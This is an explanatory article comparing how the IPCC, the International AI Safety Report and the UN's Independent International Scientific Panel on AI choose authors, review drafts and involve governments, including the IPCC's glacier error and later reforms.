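# The International AI Safety Report and the UN's AI panel compared with the IPCC: procedure, government approval and claims to neutrality

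## What are these three assessments, and why should procedure give a report authority?

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge existing research for policymakers, without doing new research. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed the evidence on global warming since 1988. Two newer efforts do similar work on artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report, for short) in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in 2025.

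Politicians and technologists have often described such bodies as an IPCC for AI. Governments treat IPCC reports as the scientific basis for climate negotiations, and an AI body that works the same way might gain the same standing. Whether the AI bodies do work the same way depends on their procedures: who picks the authors, who reads the drafts, and what governments may change.

### The three bodies

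The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC and still pay part of its costs. Member governments and the UN climate convention also contribute, according to the IPCC. Its members are 195 governments, which meet in plenary to set the rules and approve reports written by scientists. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Governments then go through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key structural feature of the IPCC and credits IPCC assessments with forming the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement.

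The AI Safety Report began at a summit of governments and AI companies that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI systems. The UK government announced in its summit statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Participating governments nominate representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but does not approve them. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International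 AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before one in Paris. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced. Shorter Key Updates come out between editions. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, reviewed research on how to manage AI risks. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It examines what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how people can reduce those risks.

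The UK will supply the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The staff are based in the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed the AI Security Institute.

The UN AI Panel has a firmer legal basis and a much shorter history. It originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The members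 must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, which they present at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the same resolution established.

The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. Panel members may also write thematic briefs on topics they choose. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

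The UN describes its panel as the first global scientific body on AI. The UK commissioned the AI Safety Report nearly two years before the General Assembly created the panel, so the description is true only in the sense that the panel is a standing institution with a mandate from the General Assembly. The AI Safety Report is a series of publications under one chair with a host government's support.

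### How an assessment differs from a study, an advisory committee and a regulator

A study produces new data, for example by testing whether an AI model will help someone write malicious software. Assessment authors read many such studies and judge how strong they are, how far they agree and what nobody has yet looked into. Under its founding terms in the Bletchley statement, the AI Safety Report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, "rather than producing new material". This still takes a great deal of judgement, because the authors must decide which papers deserve weight. Two competent groups could read the same literature and emphasise different things, so the choice of authors matters more than the word "summary" implies.

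The UN AI Panel has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members may describe what is known about a risk and the ways of reducing it, but may not tell governments which way to choose. The AI Safety Report has the same restriction, and both follow the IPCC in this. Advisory committees, by contrast, make recommendations. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which started in 2023, finished in 2024 with a set of proposals that included creating a scientific panel.

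None of the three bodies can set or enforce rules, as a regulator does. Velasco and colleagues trace this separation of assessment from regulation back to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. Its scientists evaluate the sources and effects of radiation, and other organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the results to shape safety standards. They say the separation helped the committee keep its scientific authority for nearly seventy years, including periods of serious geopolitical tension. But the committee depends on others to act on its findings. This one case is suggestive evidence at best, since radiation is a narrow subject and only 31 states take part. Still, if a finding automatically triggered a ban, every government and company with a stake in the ban would fight over the finding.

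### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Few ministers can judge for themselves whether an experiment on an AI model supports the conclusion drawn from it, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who drew it. Much of the vocabulary for discussing that decision comes from two papers by Cash, Clark and colleagues, the Harvard working paper *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that scientific information is likely to influence decisions only when its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate.

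Salience is relevance to a decision that someone faces. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall, and even an accurate forecast is of little use to them if it arrives after planting. Credibility is the belief that the findings are scientifically sound. Legitimacy is the belief among those affected that the process was fair, unbiased and open to their concerns. Cash and colleagues stress that each audience makes these judgements by its own standards, so the US Congress and a farmer in Zimbabwe may reach opposite views of the same document. They add that people more readily believe a source that others already believe.

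A report can fail on any one of the three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was a large scientific undertaking, but it addressed questions of little interest to the governments party to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC had a problem with legitimacy. Its organisers had concentrated on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and participants from developing countries began to object that the process lacked scientists and perspectives from their regions.

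Improving one quality can damage another. If a panel assessing AI's effect on jobs invites labour ministries to help set its questions, the answers will probably be more useful to the ministries, which raises salience. But an economist or trade unionist who learns of the arrangement may suspect that the ministries also influenced the answers, which lowers credibility. Excluding the ministries would protect the panel from that suspicion, but its report might then address questions that no ministry is asking. Some changes can improve all three qualities. Adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment that northern institutions dominate can bring in missing knowledge, better questions and a wider sense of ownership.

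A case studied by Cash and colleagues shows how a procedure can ease the conflict. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials needed to know how fast they were draining the aquifer. They had a say over the questions, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Government and university scientists built the model that answered these questions and kept control of the results through their own system of peer review. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser carried messages between the groups and were accountable to both. In parts of Texas without such intermediaries, local managers who were ready to regulate pumping lacked the models they needed to persuade their constituents.

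These cases are regional and concern water, weather forecasts, farming and fisheries. In the successful ones, scientists and users met regularly. A global report on AI doesn't involve such close contact with its readers. Cash and colleagues also concede that they found no formula for balancing the three qualities. Their framework is more useful for identifying where an assessment might lose its audience than for predicting whether it will.

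### Three sources of authority

Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot evaluate the science directly tend to judge it by who took part, how the participants did the work, and whether the organisation has been right before.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the Preliminary Report as "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government", as quoted by Xinhua. That description appeals largely to who took part, and so does any mention of Bengio's Turing Award. Eminent scientists give a report credibility and a wide spread of countries gives it legitimacy, but neither guarantees that the members read the evidence carefully.

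Authority can also come from how the work is done. In 2011, after an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy requiring authors, review editors and senior officials to disclose anything that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. The IPCC says the policy is meant to protect its "legitimacy, integrity, trust, and credibility". The policy let outsiders find out more about the people interpreting the climate data, without changing the data itself.

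Usefulness takes longest to establish, because it takes years to see whether the scientists were right and whether anyone made a better decision because of their work. People can check decades of IPCC reports against events. The AI Safety Report has existed only since 2024, and the UN AI Panel had published nothing before July 2026. Yet at the launch of the Preliminary Report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), which treats the findings as authoritative on the day they came out.

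So the two AI bodies have to rely for now on their participants and their procedures. Procedure is the better test, since anyone can compare the written rules with what the organisers did, without expertise in AI or a ten-year wait. Fair procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct findings, but it gives people who cannot check the findings a reason to trust them and leaves those who dislike them fewer grounds for dismissal.

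### Where the "IPCC for AI" came from

Plans for an international panel on AI predate ChatGPT. In June 2018 the Canadian and French leaders, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on AI as, in Trudeau's words, a "global point of reference" for research results and best practices. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which had fifteen founding members and in which Bengio co-chaired a working group.

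The explicit comparison with the IPCC took hold in 2023. In July Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI and named the IPCC as one possible model. In August the consultancy Eurasia Group called for an "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence" in its paper *3 Governance Regimes for AI*. In October a Financial Times article by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, used the phrase "an IPCC for AI". Eight days later they published design principles with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

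These proposals would have copied the IPCC's work of synthesis but not the role of governments, whose delegates negotiate the wording of IPCC summaries. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) praised the IPCC for staying out of primary research and policy proposals, and wanted computer scientists to run the new body "rather than political appointees or diplomats". The design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) also included "minimizing entanglement with politics".

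Ho and colleagues were more cautious about the model. They suggested that a commission might adopt line-by-line approval if legitimacy was its main concern, but warned that AI had no discipline as robust as climate science to limit political influence. They thought less formal scientific panels might do better because AI was progressing so quickly.

The UK government took up the comparison within weeks. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told the delegates at Bletchley that the idea for the report was "inspired by the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was set up". On 1 February 2024 the government said in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, that the report's guiding principles drew on "best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The rules published that day, the UK government's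 *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), contain IPCC-like commitments to objectivity, openness about sources and neutrality on policy. But they also give the chair the final decision on the wording, which no individual has over an IPCC summary. People also compare the UN AI Panel with the IPCC, as Velasco and colleagues note, although the panel's findings need no approval from the UN.

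How alike the three assessments are depends on four parts of their procedure. The first is who chooses the authors. At the IPCC, governments elect a Bureau of scientists, which selects the authors, whereas Bengio appoints the writers of the AI Safety Report and the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel. The second is who reviews the drafts and what the authors must do with the comments. The third is whether experts who still disagree at the end can put a differing view on record. The fourth is what governments may do: nominate people, comment on a text or approve it. They can hold up a sentence they dislike only if their approval is required.

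## How does the IPCC produce a report that governments have approved?

An IPCC report takes years to write, and governments approve its summary in a session during the last week or two. By then the same governments have commissioned the report, agreed its outline, nominated many of its authors and commented on a draft. The IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work. Member governments adopted this procedure in 1999 and have amended it at seven sessions since, four of them in the four years after the IPCC admitted a mistake about Himalayan glaciers.

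A full assessment consists of three working group reports, followed by a Synthesis Report that combines their findings. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways of reducing emissions. Each working group's report contains chapters, a technical summary and a Summary for Policymakers.

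### Agreeing the outline and the timetable

Work begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, Bureau members and observer organisations (outside bodies, such as universities and charities, that the IPCC admits to its sessions) nominate candidates to attend. The relevant working group's own Bureau, which consists of its elected co-chairs and vice-chairs, picks the participants. The plenary then decides whether to commission the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

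The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but governments examine it closely. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, describes delegates testing how different audiences might interpret each term, and notes that some have opposed references to "fossil fuel". Governments can also use the outline to request answers to questions that matter to them. Once they have agreed on it, the authors work on their own until the drafts are ready for review.

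The plenary works by consensus, so a few governments can delay a report even at this stage. In February 2025 delegates in Hangzhou agreed the outlines for the seventh assessment more than 30 hours after the meeting was due to end. They could not agree when the volumes would appear, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*. Many countries want all three volumes in time for the global stocktake of 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will review their collective progress. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation later.

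Some governments have argued for more time. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) records that Saudi Arabia asked for a schedule based on the time a sound assessment needs rather than on outside events. Venezuela worried that shorter cycles would disadvantage developing countries, given how fast the literature is growing. But a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the continued delay a "travesty" after the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa.

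That meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and it left the IPCC without a budget for the coming year. Governments agreed a budget for 2027 at an online session that ended on 4 December, but they put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Le Figaro that the IPCC could continue its work, "but under very difficult conditions". IPCC authors have been drafting volumes with no agreed publication date.

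### Nominating and selecting the authors

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the Bureau of the relevant working group chooses them. It can also choose people whom nobody nominated, if their publications show they are suitable. Coordinating Lead Authors are responsible for whole chapters, and Lead Authors write the sections within them. They can enlist Contributing Authors to supply text, graphs or data. All these authors are volunteers.

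Most candidates apply through a "national focal point" in their own country, often in the environment ministry or the weather service, which forwards some of the names to the IPCC, as Tandon (2025) explains in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. A government can therefore leave out a scientist it dislikes, but it has less power to keep all its scientists out, because observer organisations can nominate them too. In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from the Hangzhou meeting and reportedly ordered federal scientists to stop work on IPCC assessments. US institutions still supplied 55 authors for the seventh assessment, second only to the UK's 59. But only one came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal climate and weather agency, compared with eight in the sixth.

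The Bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and returning IPCC authors. Each team should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. The Bureau must also report to the plenary on how far it met these aims.

In August 2025, the IPCC announced that it had selected 664 authors and review editors for the seventh assessment from 3,771 nominees, or about one in six. Of those selected, 46% are women and 51% come from developing countries or economies in transition. In the sixth assessment, which had 721 authors, the shares were 33% and 44%. (The 234 authors that Ho and colleagues mention wrote only the Working Group I volume of the sixth assessment.) The IPCC says it chose 97 experts from 1,201 nominations for a special report on cities, also part of the seventh cycle, and that 53% of those chosen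 are women.

Tandon found that 42% of the seventh assessment's authors work at institutions in the global south, which is a record, although half of all authors are citizens of countries there. The two shares differ partly because many scientists from developing countries work in richer ones. Nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship, for example, work outside India. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief that researchers from the global south often find it easier to apply through a northern institution.

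In Bangkok in March 2026, Russia complained that the Bureau's selection for the seventh assessment had treated it unfairly, and argued that trust in the reports depends on taking governments' recommendations into account. The current rules allow Russia to object to the Bureau's choices but not to veto them.

### Two drafts and 206,478 comments

The authors first write a First Order Draft. Any expert may register to review it, and reviewers normally have eight weeks. In the fifth assessment, people could register by declaring their own expertise, according to the fact sheet *How does the IPCC review process work?* (IPCC, 2024). Governments receive this draft for information only.

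Governments join the review when the revised version, the Second Order Draft, is ready. They and the experts have at least eight weeks to review it together. Each government collects comments from its ministries and submits them as a single set. The reviewers also see the first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, for which the working group's co-chairs are responsible. After another revision, only governments send written comments on the summary. The Synthesis Report has one joint review by experts and governments.

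In the sixth assessment the reviewers submitted 206,478 comments in all:

| Stage of review | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Synthesis Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Order Draft | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 | – |
| Second Order Draft | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 | 6,841 |
| Final government comments | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 | – |
| All stages | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 | 6,841 |

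These totals give a comment about a misplaced comma the same weight as a challenge to a central finding, so they measure how many people looked at the drafts rather than how much the drafts improved. The authors must still address every comment, and they reply in writing to each one on the First and Second Order Drafts.

Review editors check that they do this properly. Each chapter has two to four, normally including a member of the working group's Bureau and an independent expert. They cannot be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. They have to ensure that authors give every substantive comment appropriate consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies, and then submit a written report to the governments. They do not have the last word, because the Lead Authors remain responsible for the text. (The IPCC also has rules on calibrated language and on recording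 differing views.)

The drafts stay confidential during the review. When the final report comes out, the IPCC publishes both drafts with the comments and the authors' replies. Hundreds of people work on the text, and readers can then look up who objected to a passage and how the authors answered.

### The approval session

The authors revise the Summary for Policymakers again after the last written comments. Governments then discuss it line by line in a working group session open to all member governments. They often receive the final version only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*.

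De Pryck describes how governments approve each sentence. The delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, and the authors and Bureau members sit on a podium. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, delegates ask for changes, and the authors respond and may suggest another wording. If only a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair can send them to the back of the room for a "huddle" with the authors. A wider dispute goes to a contact group, a formal side meeting chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the main room, and governments have agreed to it when nobody asks to speak. If they cannot agree, they may record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

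Appendix A states that Coordinating Lead Authors "should be consulted" to ensure that the summary is fully consistent with the main report, but it does not explicitly give them a veto over changes they think are wrong. In practice, they must confirm that the new wording matches the chapters. De Pryck found that governments generally cannot change a statement without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The IPCC's fact sheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (2024) likewise presents the authors' participation as the guarantee that changes are scientifically robust. The authors' power thus depends more on custom and on the IPCC's fear of criticism than on the written procedure. They are also under strong pressure to compromise.

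A session usually takes a week in person and two weeks online, according to De Pryck. Working Group I held its session for the sixth assessment online from 26 July to 6 August 2021, with about 300 delegates, according to IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a conference reporting service, noted that the session took eleven meeting days and finished less than an hour late. Working Group III's online session opened on 21 March 2022 and closed on 4 April, according to the Bulletin's *Summary of the 56th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022). It should have ended on 1 April, but governments did not approve the summary until 3 April, according to Bose and Bomzan's *IPCC report on 'Mitigation of Climate Change' adopted after intense wrangling* (2022).

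At the session on the Synthesis Report in March 2023, delegates worked until 2 a.m. on Thursday and then around the clock from Friday until Sunday evening. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) observed that the hours were especially hard on small delegations. A country that sends one or two people cannot follow several contact groups at once or work through the night in shifts. All governments have the same formal rights, but De Pryck notes that a small group of countries generally dominates the discussion.

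The public record of plenary meetings is also less detailed than that of the written review. In Bangkok, Germany and France objected that the IPCC's draft minutes of three earlier sessions did not identify the speakers. Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many countries had supported a position, and India argued that the numbers do not matter in a body that works by consensus. The governments put off a decision on all three sets of minutes. To learn which country said what, outsiders rely largely on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin and people who were there.

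### Approval, adoption and acceptance

News reports often describe a whole IPCC assessment as approved by governments. This is true of only a small part of the text. The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, and each applies to different documents:

| Level | What governments do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree the text line by line | Summaries for Policymakers, including that of the Synthesis Report |
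| Adoption | Discuss and agree the text section by section, roughly a page or less at a time | The longer part of the Synthesis Report; overview chapters of methodology reports, which guide countries in calculating their emissions |
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | The chapters and technical summaries of working group reports and special reports |

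Under the IPCC's rules, the Synthesis Report is meant to have a summary of 5 to 10 pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages. The working group volumes are too long and technical for governments to negotiate every sentence. Each volume must be labelled on its cover as accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

Governments must first approve a working group's summary in that group's session, and the plenary must then accept it. The plenary may note substantial disagreements but cannot change the wording, since every government could have attended the earlier session. The plenary itself approves the summary of the Synthesis Report.

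After governments accept the chapters, the authors may still correct grammar, make minor editorial changes, and make any changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the summary. A phrase that governments negotiate in the summary can therefore lead to a change in the underlying chapter. The authors must list such changes in writing, so readers can check them.

The IPCC bases technical papers on its existing reports. Experts and governments review these papers, but neither they nor workshop proceedings receive any of the three endorsements.

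### The glacier error

These layers of review did not prevent a serious error in the fourth assessment. In 2007 the Working Group II chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if they kept shrinking at the same rate. Glaciers of that size cannot melt so quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in the magazine New Scientist. Reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the final chapter kept the date.

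The date did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments had not approved it line by line. They had only accepted the volume that contained it. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and acknowledged that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

The error was in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages, and it did not undermine the case that humans are warming the planet. But the admission came two months after someone published stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, when critics were already accusing the field of exaggeration. Another error soon emerged, about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures.

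The Council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It judged the assessment process successful overall but found that the IPCC had not kept up with the growing scale and political importance of its work. It recommended an executive committee to act between plenaries, clearer criteria for choosing authors, firmer rules on sources that had not been peer-reviewed, more consistent language about uncertainty, and a conflict-of-interest policy.

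The Council also recommended that review editors "fully exercise their authority" to make sure that authors considered the comments (quoted in IPCC, 2011). It wanted the editors to summarise the most significant issues soon after each review, so that authors could answer those in detail and the rest briefly. A volume receives tens of thousands of comments, and a serious objection is easily lost among the trivial ones, which is roughly what had happened to the doubts about 2035.

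### What the IPCC changed

Governments rewrote much of Appendix A in 2011. They raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four and welcomed new guidance on the editors' role. They also confirmed that experts could sign up as reviewers themselves, whereas the old text had invited governments to nominate them. The Council had suggested a lighter workload for authors, but the IPCC still provides a written reply to each comment on the two main drafts.

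The rules on literature now address the glacier problem almost directly. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments, companies and other organisations, but must check the quality and validity of each source before using it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media and broadcasts are not acceptable. An author today could still cite a WWF report, but would have to check where its figures came from.

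In May 2011 the IPCC also adopted a protocol for dealing with alleged errors. Anyone who suspects an error can write to the secretariat, which passes the claim to the current co-chairs of the working group. If they and their Bureau think the claim may be justified, they consult the chapter's authors. When the authors agree there is a mistake, they normally draft a correction for the Bureau to approve. When they disagree, the co-chairs appoint a small group to look at the text. If that does not settle the matter, the IPCC chair appoints at least three experts who did not help write the chapter. Most of these steps have a two-month deadline. If the authors accept that there is an error but nobody can agree on the correction, the IPCC may publish a "contested erratum" explaining that the issue must wait for a later assessment.

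The protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Critics cannot use it to introduce newer research or reargue a judgement. Without this limit, they could report any finding they disputed as an error.

The 2011 conflict-of-interest policy, which requires disclosure, also covers the staff who support the working groups. According to the IPCC, the committee that oversees the policy consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts appointed by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Most of the people who judge conflicts of interest are therefore senior IPCC officials who are themselves subject to the policy.

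The conflict-of-interest policy doesn't exclude everyone with a commercial tie. The IPCC checked every author it appointed to the seventh assessment for conflicts beforehand, but Tandon found that they included an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people from a Saudi petroleum research centre. One argument for including them is that they may know things about the oil industry that university scientists don't, though they also have an interest in the outcome.

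The changes make it harder for authors to ignore a reviewer who has noticed an error, and they give outsiders a way to get a mistake corrected after publication. They don't guarantee that the IPCC would catch another error like the 2035 date for Himalayan glaciers, because someone still has to notice it and persist with the objection.

The IPCC already used the basic sequence of outline, nomination, drafts and approval before the glacier affair. Most of the rules it added in 2011 responded to particular failures, and governments agreed to them within about a year of the Council's report. Governments have found it much harder to improve the rules without a scandal. The IPCC is supposed to review its procedures at least every five years, and in March 2026 the Bureau proposed twelve topics for review, including author selection, review editors, conflicts of interest and the use of AI. Many governments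 said that the existing rules worked well and needed only small adjustments. India and Saudi Arabia opposed a time limit for the review, and they and Kenya rejected a sentence describing the rules as robust. After four days the plenary agreed only to return to the subject at future sessions, "as appropriate".

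## Who chooses the authors of the AI assessments, and what interests do they bring?

An elected Bureau chooses the IPCC's authors, but neither AI body has such a Bureau. The Chair alone appoints the AI Safety Report's writers. Members of the UN AI Panel applied in an open competition. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them.

### The powers of the Chair

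The rules that the UK government published in February 2024 give the Chair of the AI Safety Report "ultimate responsibility" for it. The Chair makes the final decision on the report's scope and content, including the wording, and on who joins the Writing Group. The Chair also appoints a group of senior advisers. Under the rules, writers should come from a range of backgrounds and experts should hold a range of views, but there is no minimum for any region, sex or discipline and no requirement for an open call. The secretariat handles recruitment paperwork and may suggest names.

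Governments nominate only the Expert Advisory Panel, which should meet at least twice while each report is being developed, with the Chair presiding. Governments used their nominations differently, according to the member list the UK published for the *International AI Safety Report* in July 2025. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, and the United States nominated a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony. Some members can speak for a ministry and others probably can't, but none can add or remove writers.

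The UK government had a large say in who wrote the report because it chose Bengio as chair. The other countries at Bletchley agreed to support the project, but they did not elect its chair the way IPCC members elect their Bureau.

The 2024 rules cover only the first report, including its interim version and the full edition of January 2025. They call for a review and an update before any later report. The UK does not appear to have published an update, although work on the second edition began in February 2025. By autumn 2025, the only change recorded on the government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report* rules was a new list of advisers.

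The second edition describes a more collective arrangement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that, under the Chair's leadership, the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". The disclaimer in the same document repeats that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. Both statements can be true if Bengio rarely overrules the team, but they don't specify what happens when the Chair and the writers disagree. The 2024 rules did, and an outsider cannot tell whether that provision still applies.

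Control over scope has already changed the report's content. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI systems can do. Bengio explains in the foreword that the change followed extensive consultation and that the narrower report would complement other work, including the UN AI Panel's. That is a reasonable division of labour. The team made the change within a year, whereas at the IPCC, member governments would have had to agree on it in plenary. The narrower scope also makes people who study frontier risks look more qualified to write the report.

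### The writers of the 2026 edition

Apart from the Chair, 33 people wrote the 2026 edition: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a Writing Group of 24. Fourteen of them work at universities, including Oxford, Stanford and Princeton, and four at research institutes such as Inria in France. Twelve work at non-profits, think tanks and other small research organisations. One works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the UK government, and two list themselves as independent.

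None of the 33 writers lists an AI developer as an employer, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on a draft. This keeps the developers' staff out of the writing, but the writers have to rely on publications and reviewers to learn what happens inside those companies.

Non-commercial interests also matter. Several of the smaller organisations, including SaferAI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, work mainly on the risks or governance of advanced AI. Their staff know the literature well but have a professional stake in other people taking those risks seriously. A critic could say the same of climate scientists at the IPCC. The best protection is to include people who start from other assumptions, and Bengio included some. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan was one of the 24 senior advisers. They wrote *AI Snake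 Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI.

The team is less varied geographically. Nearly all the writers work for organisations in Europe or North America, though Concordia AI, in Beijing, is an exception. The senior advisers are slightly more varied and include two professors from Tsinghua University in China, one from Brazil and one from Chile. Countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia have nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on the text but do not write it. Unlike the IPCC, the AI Safety Report has no rule that every chapter team must include people from developing countries, so it is vulnerable to the complaint that developing countries made about the early IPCC.

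The 2024 principles promised that reports would be transparent about "the interests of those contributing". The contributor list in the 2026 edition gives names and employers but omits shareholdings, consultancies, research grants and earlier jobs, any of which could matter as much as a current employer.

### How the UN filled 40 places

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN AI Panel, asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and to recommend 40 people. Candidates needed outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and UN employees could not serve. The list had to balance disciplines, regions and sexes, and the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

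Under the final text, governments can nominate experts to the UN panel, but the Secretary-General does not have to choose them. This wording came out of a dispute. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose role in guiding the panel. Countries of the global north strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and so knows that side of the argument best.

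The resolution also allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation. An earlier draft from June (UN, 2025) capped only nationality, so one company or university could have filled several seats with people from different countries. An article in Tech Policy Press warned that the limit might exclude world-class candidates. Two members work at Princeton and two at ETH Zurich, so both universities have reached the limit.

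The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It required applicants to apply in English, fill in an online form and email a CV of no more than three pages, for a job that is unpaid. The United Nations reports that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. The IPCC took about one nominee in six for its seventh assessment, but it needed hundreds of authors, and governments had already screened many of the names.

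The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres used their review to draw up a list of exactly 40 names. The US diplomat Lauren Lovelace complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen them. Her complaint has some basis. The criteria were public, but the resolution did not oblige Guterres to publish a longer shortlist or to explain why he chose one qualified person over another. The IPCC's Bureau must at least report to the plenary on how far its choices met its aims. However, a more open selection would probably not have won the US vote, because the United States objected to the UN having such a panel at all.

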